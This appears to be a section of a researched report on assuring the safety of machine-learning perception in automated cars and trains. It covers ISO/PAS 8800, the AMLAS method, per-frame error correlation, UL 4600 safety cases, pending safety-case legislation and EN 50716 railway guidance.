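The vehicle-level analysis sets a maximum number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not state the number. If the limit were one, and the car met 50 stop signs in that distance, it could miss at most 2% of them. The engineers then consider how many frames the decision software needs, how fast the car might be travelling and how well it brakes on a bad surface. They arrive at three requirements for the detector:

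- It must correctly detect a stop sign in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres on the car's planned path.
- The chance that it reports a stop sign where none exists must be below 1% per frame.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Neither Hawkins nor the specification shows how to get from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its components. It argues that no such breakdown exists for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

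Even a numerical requirement can be ambiguous. In Hawkins's version, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame" where no sign exists, which a reader could take as permission to be wrong 99% of the time. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and sets a clear limit of less than 1%. At 30 frames per second, even a 1% rate would mean a false detection about every three seconds, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

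#### From three requirements to one score

Hawkins next combines the three requirements into a single one, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, which engineers can calculate directly from labelled images. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the model reports. If engineers lower the confidence threshold for reporting a sign, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mAP averages this over several cases, such as different types of sign. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough.

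This is the weakest step in the example. A model could find 90% of stop signs, never report a false one, and be unable to find the other 10% at any setting. Its precision would be 1 up to a recall of 0.9, so its score would be exactly 0.90. It would pass but still fail the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames.

The position requirement has a similar problem. Suppose a distant sign fills a box ten pixels square, and the model draws one eleven pixels square. The overlap is about 83%, which would usually count as correct. But if the sign is 80 metres away and the car estimates distance only from the box's size, it will place the sign about seven metres too close.

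Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the 0.90 threshold, and proposes to show that a box which violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that a sign placed more than 1.2 metres out will always fail the model's test, because the test result is what the assessor will see.

A second model requirement is that the score hold across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. Domain experts choose these features and their ranges, so the requirement covers only the conditions they think of.

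#### From the score to the data and tests

The developer has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of traffic sign, and wants to use the detector in Britain. Hawkins gives five example requirements for the data.

| Dataset requirement | How the developer meets it | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, but it has comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the model will work equally well with both cameras |
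| All the signs are ones found on UK roads | The developer removes signs that Britain does not use | Whether the rest include enough of the signs that only Britain uses |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained staff draw the boxes, and the developer checks a random sample | How many labelling errors are tolerable |
| Every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | The developer merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and drops surplus speed-limit signs | Whether merged classes still meet the requirement |
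| The data include every viable combination of conditions | The developer generates synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy rain | Which combinations are viable, and whether synthetic rain looks real enough |

The last requirement is demanding because the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage produce 1,728 combinations. One image of each of the 43 classes in every combination would take 74,304 images, well over the number in the dataset. The developer must therefore exclude many combinations as unrealistic or rely heavily on synthetic images.

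The developer then trains many candidate models, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, reasoning that both vehicles encounter similar scenes. The developer chooses a model that meets the requirements and is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other candidate makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other. Several models can satisfy this condition, so somebody has to choose among them by deciding how many false detections of a stop sign are as bad as one missed sign.

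The aim is to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. People who did not develop the model assemble the verification data and include difficult cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. The developer adds artificial haze to the images and finds that the score stays at or above 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. This level is a setting in the test software, and Hawkins does not convert it into metres of visibility or compare the result with human drivers. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the plot of score against haze illustrative, and would accept it as evidence of robustness only if 0.5 exceeds the haze expected in normal operation.

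The test results support the claim that the model meets its performance and robustness requirements. That claim helps support the top-level claim that the detector satisfies the vehicle engineers' requirements in its defined environment. Hawkins expects a real project to repeat this process many times. For instance, if the detector fails in thick fog, the vehicle engineers might restrict the car to lighter fog.

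### AMLAS, the method from York

The stop-sign example closely follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Paterson, Hawkins and their colleagues at York developed for any industry. The table compares the six stages of AMLAS with the most similar clauses of ISO/PAS 8800.

| AMLAS stage | What the developer argues | Nearest clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's role, environment and allocated safety requirements are clear | 9 |
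| 2. Requirements | The model's performance and robustness requirements preserve the intent of the allocated ones | 9 |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | 11 |
| 4. Learning | The type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate | 10 |
| 5. Verification | Independent tests, and formal proofs where feasible, show that the model meets its requirements | 12 |
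| 6. Deployment | The model still works on the vehicle's hardware, and monitoring will catch assumptions that fail | 12, 14 |

Each stage has an argument pattern, a diagram of claims, reasoning and evidence with blanks for the developer to fill in. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety arguments. In the verification pattern, the claim that tests show a requirement is satisfied depends on three others: the model passed, the test data were sufficient, and the test platform was representative of the real one. A developer with only a passing score can see from the diagram that the other two claims still lack support.

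The deployment stage addresses problems that tests on the developer's own computers would miss. In the stop-sign example, the car's small computer needs a lighter version of the detector, with weights stored less precisely. This may make the detector less accurate, so the developer repeats the verification on the car's hardware.

AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 agree on most of the process, but this doesn't independently confirm that either works. Hawkins sits on the British committee that follows ISO's work on the specification, and Paterson and colleagues list the draft among the guidance that AMLAS supported. The two differ mainly in how they treat the argument's structure. AMLAS is built around argument patterns, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 leaves its example argument to an annex. ISO/PAS 8800 also has separate clauses for safety analysis and for confidence in the software tools that developers use to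 train models.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, a wildfire alarm and software that recommends treatment for sepsis. These projects show that people can follow the method, but not that the resulting products are safer. Paterson and colleagues say it remains unclear how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify the four data criteria on safety grounds, and how to check that the evidence stays valid in use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development. The deployment stage partly addresses this criticism by requiring monitoring, but Paterson and colleagues are still working on a framework for assurance throughout a product's life.

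### Can an error rate per frame support a claim about the car?

Suppose a car approaches 100 stop signs and its camera records 40 frames of each, or 4,000 in total. A detector that is right in 95% of frames misses the sign in 200. If those misses are spread evenly, at two per sign, the car still stops every time. But they could all fall on five signs, which the detector would then miss in every frame. A developer who measures only the average over frames cannot distinguish these two cases.

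Errors are more likely to be concentrated than spread out. Consecutive frames show the same sign from nearly the same angle, so a branch that hides it in one frame will probably hide it in the next. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likewise says that neighbouring errors in estimated distance are likely to be correlated.

Correlation between misses can greatly increase the calculated risk. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car's software stops tracking a stationary vehicle ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 5% of frames independently, the chance of missing all 14 frames would be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If each miss instead made the next one 90% likely, with the same overall miss rate of 5%, the chance would be about 1 in 80.

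Simulations also support this. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car with imperfect perception followed another vehicle. The car avoided more collisions as the share of successful detections rose to about 75%, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps between detections mattered much more, and a car with a low detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

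Correlation also determines how strict a model requirement has to be. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) considers a detector that warns pilots of "No Entry" signs as an aircraft taxis. The detector has 12 images in which to find a sign, and the safety analysis allows a 2 × 10⁻⁴ probability of failure from missed signs. If one detection were enough to raise the alarm and misses were independent, the model could miss 49% of images and still meet the target, because 0.49¹² is just under 2 × 10⁻⁴. If all 12 images always failed together, it could miss only 0.02%, a limit more than 2,000 times stricter.

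The argument must therefore justify the step from single frames to dangerous sequences. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a "linking expression", a formula that uses the probabilities of errors in single frames to put an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ with the driving conditions, since errors may be more closely related in fog than in sunshine. It also has to cover errors other than missed objects. For example, if a detector repeatedly misplaces an oncoming car, the software may miscalculate the car's speed and turn left across its path.

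An error rate can also exaggerate the danger. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates that only 19.9% of severe perception errors would lead to failures of the whole vehicle, because the rest would occur in traffic situations that were not dangerous. The calculation assumes that the detector is equally likely to miss something at any speed, which the paper acknowledges may not be entirely true.

#### When the test data do not match the road

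Pai defines a model's probability of failure as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong, so it depends on how often each input occurs as well as on the model. Suppose a detector finds stop signs in 97% of clear frames and 50% of foggy ones. If 2% of the test frames are foggy, it scores 96% and meets the 95% requirement. On a route where 10% of frames are foggy, the same detector scores 92% and does not meet it.

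A developer who has separate results for clear and foggy frames, and knows how common fog is on the route, can correct the estimate for fog, but not for a condition missing from the tests, such as snow stuck to the face of a sign.

AMLAS recommends adding difficult cases to the verification data. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but a score on such data does not estimate how often the detector will fail in ordinary driving. To estimate that, the developer needs a separate sample that reflects the operational design domain.

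A measured error rate can therefore support a claim about the car, but only under demanding conditions. The simplest way to handle correlation is to count missed signs instead of missed frames, which matches the original limit on misses per 1,000 miles. This requires video of many complete approaches to different signs, and the amount needed grows quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. A developer with only frame-by-frame results should state their assumptions about correlation in the safety argument and give evidence for them. An assessor should be wary of any calculation that multiplies the error rates of successive frames without such evidence.

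### From specification to full standard

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the principles of established kinds of machine learning but not the details of particular methods, even deep neural networks. The gaps are larger for newer systems. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as part of a vehicle's control system. It finds that the specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, which is whether a system's behaviour matches human intentions. It also constructs a safety argument about steering commands that arrive too late, and finds the solutions in both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete.

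ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026. In June, it started work on a technical report that applies the existing specification to automotive examples. On 7 October, it registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will contain definitions and concepts. Part 2 will set general requirements and a lifecycle for any AI technology, and later parts will add more detailed requirements for particular methods such as machine learning.

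Both parts are at an early stage, so the 2024 specification is still current. The planned split between general and detailed documents resembles the one Robens's committee recommended for British factories, but the committee wanted the details to be guidance, and ISO plans to make them requirements. Carmakers may therefore face more prescriptive rules for machine learning once the later parts appear.

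## How does UL 4600 combine a safety case with a checklist?

UL 4600 is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, whereas ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the AI components inside one. Most of UL 4600's 281 pages list topics to consider when writing the safety case. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a non-profit US standards body, published the first edition on 1 April 2020. The lead technical contributor was Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who was also chief technology officer of Edge Case Research, a company that works on the safety of automated vehicles.

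According to UL (2020), the standard mandates no technology, sets no acceptable level of risk and contains no pass or fail criteria for a vehicle's performance. A developer can build a car with or without laser sensors. Koopman says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that the developer has much less freedom in how to explain that the car is safe. UL says this approach "prescribes topics" for the safety case.

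The safety case must cover everything the vehicle's safety depends on, which the standard calls the "item". For a driverless taxi, this could include the maps it downloads and the staff who clean its sensors. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) excludes the duties of human drivers and most of information security. Developers can use ISO 26262 and similar standards for parts of the work. Koopman's unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as a framework that those standards fit into.

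The developer also decides what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a vehicle is safe under UL 4600 if its remaining risk is acceptable, as defined in the safety case. One developer might aim to match the average for all human drivers, including drunk and tired ones, while another aims to match a sober and attentive driver. UL 4600 does not prescribe either target, but each developer would have to argue that its own is suitable.

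### What a clause contains

Each clause states a requirement and lists "prompt elements", which are hazards, methods or pitfalls that the developer should consider. Each prompt element has one of four grades, which determines how easily the developer can leave it out.

| Grade | Can the developer leave the prompt out? |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | No |
| Required | Only if it cannot apply, such as a prompt about laser sensors for a vehicle that has none |
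| Highly recommended | Yes, but the developer must record a good reason |
| Recommended | Yes, without giving a reason |

UL 4600's wording resembles the grades in IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, but those standards grade development techniques, and their grades become stricter at higher integrity levels. UL 4600 mostly grades topics, which a developer can address using any technique that works.

The clause on perception, numbered 8.4.1 in the draft that UL's committee voted on in December 2019, requires the vehicle's perception to perform acceptably. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the developer must support this claim with at least the false negative rate, which is how often the system misses a real object, and the false positive rate, which is how often it reports an object that does not exist. The developer may add other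 relevant metrics and may choose how to run the tests.

The clause therefore prescribes two measurements but no passing score. A developer whose system misses one pedestrian in 10,000 has to argue that this is good enough. That argument will depend on the rest of the vehicle, for instance on whether a runtime monitor would brake for the pedestrians the system misses.

Another prompt, which is highly recommended, is to add up the risks of the whole vehicle. Suppose a developer shows that each of 1,000 separate hazards causes a fatal crash no more than once in a billion hours. Each hazard looks negligible, but together they could cause a fatal crash every million hours. A developer who cannot quantify some of the hazards may depart from the prompt, but has to explain why and still needs another way to judge the total risk.

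### One prompt, three responses

Suppose the perception clause also contained a highly recommended prompt to report missed detections separately for people whose appearance is unusual for a detector, such as wheelchair users. The prompt and the three companies that respond to it are invented.

The first company runs robotaxis in a city and records 3,000 encounters with wheelchair users. Its detector finds the wheelchair user in time in every encounter. If the encounters are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about one in 1,000. It argues that this rate is low enough because a separate radar system would brake for most of the people the detector missed. The company has answered the prompt, though an assessor might still object that it filmed the same few volunteers hundreds of times.

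The second company runs trucks on a motorway where pedestrians are not allowed. It has too little data to calculate a miss rate for wheelchair users, so it records a justified deviation from the prompt and gives its reasons. Its trucks brake for any obstacle in their lane without needing to classify it, and the company has tested this with obstacles as low as a seated person. It promises to reconsider if the trucks start using other roads. If the prompt were graded "required", the company could not leave it out on these grounds, because people sometimes get out of broken-down vehicles on motorways, and some of them use wheelchairs.

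The third company runs robotaxis in the same city as the first. It declines to report separate figures because its detector finds 99.95% of all pedestrians. This omission is unacceptable because the prompt is meant to reveal the failures that such an average can hide.

The second and third companies look the same on paper, since each has written a reason beside a prompt it did not follow, and only an assessor who understands the reasons can tell them apart.

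### Who judges the safety case?

In the first edition, the development team assessed the technical content of its own safety case, and an independent assessor mainly audited whether the case was complete and traceable. Such an assessor might have accepted the third company's entry because it gave a reason where one was required.

Under the second edition, published on 15 March 2022, the development team still vets its own safety case, but the independent assessor now examines the technical substance as well as the form, as Koopman, author of *The UL 4600 Guidebook* (2022), explains. This broader role for the assessor was probably the edition's most important change. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* also lists revised requirements for sensors, object tracking and getting in and out of the vehicle safely.

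The third edition followed in March 2023 and extended the standard to heavy trucks. UL had begun work on a separate truck standard, but the committee decided that automated trucks and cars were too similar to need one.

Independent assessors may work for the developer if they operate at arm's length from the development team. The standard's designers originally called for external assessment, partly for transparency. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside body such as TÜV, but the standard does not require it.

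The results can also remain private. The assessment report records how far the developer has met the requirements without revealing the contents of the safety case, and UL awards no special certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". This protects trade secrets, but passengers cannot tell a carefully assessed vehicle from one whose maker only claims to have followed the standard.

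### Checking the argument on the road

A safety case written before launch contains predictions, and some of them will be wrong. UL 4600 therefore uses safety performance indicators (SPIs) to measure whether the safety case's claims and assumptions still hold. In a presentation for Edge Case Research, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) list three questions for SPIs: whether the vehicle behaves safely, whether the assumptions are true, and whether data from the road look as the developer expected. When an SPI raises an alert, the developer finds and corrects the root cause, which might be in the training data or in how staff operate the vehicles.

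Suppose a developer assumes in its safety case that the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path at most once in ten million miles, and the fleet has driven two million miles. At that rate, the developer would expect 0.2 misses. The chance of at least one is 18%, so a single miss is weak evidence that the argument is wrong. The chance of three or more is about 0.1%, so three misses would be strong evidence that the detector is worse than assumed, even if a backup system braked each time and nobody was hurt.

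ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to collect field data and re-evaluate the safety argument. UL 4600's safety performance indicators (SPIs) make this more precise by tying each measurement to a particular claim or assumption, such as how often the fleet will encounter fog. But SPIs work only if the developer can observe the failure. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian, the mistake will go unrecorded unless another sensor detects the person or someone reviews the video.

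### Does a list of prompts become a checklist?

Koopman describes the prompts as a list of "Did you think of that?" items. They include lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. A purely goal-based standard would require teams to think of all these items unaided, which few would do. Koopman also compares UL 4600 to a standard that helps manufacturers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, avoid overlooking hazards on a known list.

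One objection is that such a long list becomes a checklist itself. Koopman replies to complaints about the length of UL 4600 that developers only have to deal with the items that matter for their vehicle. This answers the complaint about workload better than the worry about box-ticking, because a team must write down a reason even to dismiss a highly recommended prompt. If the launch date is near, engineers may spend their time completing entries instead of looking for hazards specific to their vehicle, and the assessor may spend it checking that every entry exists. Lord Cullen had the same worry about offshore oil regulations.

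The 2023 edition includes wording meant to prevent this. It describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, calls the prompt lists non-exhaustive, and expects teams to add items for their own vehicles and operating conditions. An assessor could check whether they have. A developer that has tested in a new city for a year without adding anything to the list has probably treated it as complete.

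The list also needs regular updates. In 2020, UL expected to revise the standard about once a year, but the most recent edition dates from March 2023. That was seven months before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

An outdated prompt list does less damage than an outdated technique table, which can lead a developer to use an inferior method. If the list omits a new hazard, the developer has to find it, as they would without a list. The prompts are therefore likely to improve a safety case as long as the assessor judges the quality of the answers. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this because developers do not have to publish their safety cases.

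### Who uses UL 4600?

Most public evidence that UL 4600 is used comes from organisations with an interest in it. UL Standards & Engagement, which now publishes the standard, says that autonomous trucking companies use it. It quotes Gatik, which makes driverless deliveries for retailers such as Walmart, as saying that the standard is the foundation of its safety case framework. Gatik's statement does not establish that an independent assessor has found that its trucks conform to the standard.

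Fratrik and Nneji listed Argo AI, Aurora, Baidu, Nissan and Uber's self-driving division among the standard's supporters in 2020. Supporting the standard did not necessarily mean using it. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at the Uber division, sat on the committee that approved the standard, but Uber had already published its own safety case framework in July 2019. Beuse warned that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

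Engineers have also begun to combine UL 4600 with newer standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) uses UL 4600 to structure the claims and evidence, and pairs it with ISO 5083, which focuses on how to design, verify and validate an automated driving system.

### Safety cases in vehicle law

UL 4600 is voluntary, but lawmakers have started to include safety cases in vehicle regulation. Conventional US vehicle standards set objective performance requirements, and manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet them. The BUILD America 250 Act, a transport funding bill, would keep self-certification for automated commercial vehicles, but under a standard that requires a safety case. The standard would cover heavy trucks, large passenger vehicles and vehicles carrying hazardous materials, and exclude most robotaxis.

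The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard. According to the law firm Sidley's analysis, *The BUILD America 250 Act*, the safety case would have to describe, among other things, the system's main hardware and software, its operational design domain, the engineering methods and a cybersecurity plan. It would also have to support the conclusion that the vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver.

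The bill is stricter than UL 4600 about the goal, because the developer could not choose a lower level of safety. But the comparison with human drivers leaves some questions open. In the announcement of another book, *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman asks which human driver the comparison refers to, under what conditions, and whether a fall in total deaths would be acceptable if more pedestrians died.

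The bill sets some requirements itself rather than leaving them to the manufacturer's safety case or later regulation. Every automated school bus and every automated truck with a placarded hazardous load would need a human operator on board. Remote drivers would need a commercial licence and would have to work in the United States.

The bill is vaguer about who checks the argument. Manufacturers would certify their own vehicles, and Sidley expects questions about how regulators would decide whether a safety case is adequate. A separate bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would give safety cases even more legal weight. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, states could not ban the sale of an automated vehicle if its manufacturer had developed a safety case that complied with the Act. If federal officials rarely examined the quality of safety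 cases, states could be unable to ban the sale of a vehicle with a poor one.

Neither bill has become law. A House committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Davis (2026), who works for a campaign group that opposes the bill, writes in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House never debated it and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress meets in January, when unfinished bills lapse. But Rick Larsen, the likely next chair of the committee, does not plan to start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*), so the safety case requirement may return in 2027.

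Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, a higher standard than the average motorist meets. The government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and a company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act leaves the details of the evidence to regulations. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose review led to the Act, had recommended that applicants submit a safety case. In 2025 the government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

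The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted UN Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass or fail criteria, according to session records published by GlobalAutoRegs. At the same session, the forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation, which also requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

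Regulation No. 185 uses the approval system common in Europe and Japan, in which a government authority examines the manufacturer's evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. Someone outside the company therefore assesses the safety case, which neither UL 4600 nor the American bill guarantees. But the authority's staff will need to understand learned software well enough to challenge the company that built it. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one could not take effect before late December 2026.

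## How do railways treat a technique their software standard advises against?

European rail standards make technique tables part of a safety case. EN 50129 requires the developer of a safety-related electronic system, such as signalling equipment, to write a safety case for it. EN 50716 covers the software and grades development techniques by integrity level. According to *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025), a presentation from the International Union of Railways, the developer must show under EN 50129 that it has dealt with every identified source of error, and under EN 50716 that each piece of software matches its detailed specification. A learned detector has no such specification, so it already has trouble meeting EN 50716 before anyone assesses the wider safety case.

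### The grade for machine learning

EN 50716 comes from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), to give the standard its title, replaced separate software standards for signalling and for trains. It uses five integrity levels, starting with Basic Integrity, for functions whose effect on safety is too small for SIL 1. These are some of the entries in Table A.3, which covers software architecture:

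| Technique | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive programming | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Diverse programming | No recommendation | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Safety bag (an external monitor) | No recommendation | Recommended | Recommended |
| Artificial intelligence and machine learning | No recommendation | Not recommended | Not recommended |

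The railway standard's entry for machine learning is stricter than the one in IEC 61508, which is neutral at SIL 1. The railway entry also clearly covers an obstacle detector, because it is not limited to fault correction.

A developer may still use machine learning at SIL 1 to 4, but must record the reasons in the project's Software Quality Assurance Plan or in a document the plan refers to. An assessor then decides whether to accept those reasons. The assessor may work for the supplier, the customer or an outside firm, but must be organisationally independent of the project team.

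EN 50716 lists approved combinations of conventional techniques. If a developer uses one of them, the assessor must accept the choice and check only that the team applied it correctly. If a developer uses any other combination, the assessor "may" find the justification acceptable. A company that chooses machine learning therefore cannot know in advance whether the assessor will accept its justification.

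Recording the reasons is easier than meeting the rest of the standard, which still applies. For example, traceability is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4, but according to the standard's own guidance, machine learning does not provide it. The guidance also lists four challenges that no technique, existing or under development, can be relied on to solve. These are incomplete training data, software that nobody can analyse, uncertainty about what the software has learned, and deliberate attacks, in which a small change to an image can completely change the result.

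### The 2026 draft amendment

In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, with comments due by 26 June. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) states that the amendment is meant to clear up misunderstandings about AI. The draft leaves every grade unchanged and adds no technical requirements. The committee explains that less restrictive rules are hard to justify because standards for verifying AI in safety-critical work are still at an early stage.

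Table A.3 applies to functions that operate while the railway is running, not directly to support tools or the production of source code. An engineer could therefore use a language model to draft braking software without the "not recommended" grade applying. The distinction is reasonable because people can check the drafted code by ordinary methods.

AI tools still have to meet the standard's general requirements for tools. To make results reproducible years later, CENELEC advises developers to record the model versions they use and to consider keeping local copies, because the models behind cloud-based tools can change. The catalogue entry for the draft gives April 2027 as the publication date.

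### Three routes to accepting a risk

A train also needs approval under the EU's common safety method (Regulation 402/2013). The method gives applicants three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow a code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. Applicants turn to explicit estimation when they cannot use the other two. The French railway safety authority, EPSF, discusses all three in *Conditions for authorising the use of systems incorporating machine learning algorithms* (2023). The authorisation covers the whole train, so nobody approves a learned component by itself.

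*Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) applies the three routes to the system that watches the track on a driverless train. The system must recognise dangerous objects in the space the train will pass through, and people close enough to be sucked in as it passes. It must also avoid needless emergency braking.

A code of practice offers little guidance on machine learning. Thomas and Conrad find no generally accepted rules for its safety-critical use in railways or any other industry. EN 50716 names the technique but sets no conditions for accepting it. An applicant can still follow the standard for the computer that runs the detector and for the conventional software around it.

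Comparison with a similar system does not work either. Driverless metros have operated for years, but in a protected environment where obstacles are much less of a problem. The other possible comparison is with a human driver. A simple assumption of one driver error per 1,000 hours would set a fairly demanding target for the detector. But Thomas and Conrad cite a statistical study of accidents that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility.

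That figure does not mean a detector that finds 31% of obstacles is as good as a driver. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 800 metres to stop, so a driver who spots a person at 300 metres will still hit them. A fair comparison would count only the obstacles that drivers could have seen in time to stop. Thomas and Conrad say that researchers are still working out how to measure drivers' performance.

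#### What explicit estimation requires

That leaves explicit risk estimation, where the regulation sets a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for functions whose failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, and 10⁻⁷ for less severe "critical" accidents. An applicant may use a less strict target if it can show that the country's existing level of safety will not fall. Published analyses disagree about the right target for obstacle detection. One that Thomas and Conrad cite assigns SIL 1 to SIL 3 to selected driving functions, while the German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, meaning the system may miss one obstacle in 100.

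Whether a 1% miss rate is good enough depends on how often obstacles appear. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 100,000 hours, a system that misses 1% of them will fail once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ times per hour. On a line with ten times as many obstacles, it will fail ten times as often.

The target also determines whether testing can confirm that it has been met. A developer could be 95% confident of meeting the 1% target after 299 independent encounters without a miss, but a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour is far too low for tests to confirm.

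Redundancy can make the target easier to reach. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes several independent detection channels for driverless freight trains. Two channels that each miss 10% of obstacles would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. Fog that makes both channels miss the same obstacles could remove most of that benefit.

Some errors are also more dangerous than others. In EPSF's simplified example, a detector classifies what is ahead as clear track, a person, an animal, a tree, a rock or smoke. The train brakes for solid obstacles but speeds up for smoke, because a fire beside the track could spread to a stationary train. Mistaking a tree for a rock does no harm, but mistaking a person for smoke makes the train accelerate towards them. EPSF therefore wants the developer to demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within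 a defined scope of use.

EPSF has three other requirements. The operator must keep monitoring the component's accuracy, since new signals or ageing cameras could reduce it. Investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did before an accident, which at present means freezing the model before it enters service and recording its inputs. People who rely on the component's outputs or investigate its failures must have the skills and tools to question those outputs.

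These are goals with few prescribed methods. EPSF says it has no expertise in machine learning, and it does not specify how a developer could show that training images are representative or how many tests would be enough. The note presents initial ideas for discussion, so it does not bind applicants.

### How safe.trAIn built its argument

safe.trAIn tried to construct a safety argument for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train in an open environment. The German economics ministry helped to fund it. According to Thomas and Conrad, the strategy had five pillars:

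- development processes adapted to perception
- unconventional forms of redundancy in the system's architecture
- an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour
- tests with real and simulated data
- monitoring in operation, including a check for inputs unlike the training data

In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) start the argument from a list of known weaknesses in AI systems, which they call safety concerns. The developers break each concern down into specific goals and write a pass-or-fail requirement for each goal. They then apply tests and corrective measures until the system passes.

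The example used to illustrate the method is a track detector, which marks the pixels in a camera image that show the track. The table gives one check for each of three concerns.

| Concern | How the developers check it | What experts must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Train one model on accurate labels and an otherwise identical one on deliberately inaccurate labels, then compare their scores | How large a difference is acceptable |
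| Gap between synthetic and real images | Compare the detector's scores and the activity of its neurons on both kinds of image | How similar the results must be |
| Lack of robustness | Alter real images to simulate conditions such as poor light or a dirty lens, then test the detector on them | What score is sufficient, and whether the list of conditions is complete |

Schnitzer and colleagues put the results into a table, partly because IEC 61508 uses tables. Their table contains no approved thresholds, so a team of safety, AI and railway experts has to set and justify each threshold.

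The choice of measure needs as much scrutiny as the threshold. The suggested measure is intersection over union, which is the area that both the detector and the correct label mark as track, divided by the area that either marks. Track looks narrower with distance, so the distant part fills few pixels. On straight, level track visible from 10 metres ahead, everything beyond 100 metres makes up only 1% of the track's area in the image. A detector that missed all of it could still score 99%, although a fast train needs track detection well beyond 100 metres. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds for one component can create false confidence about the whole system.

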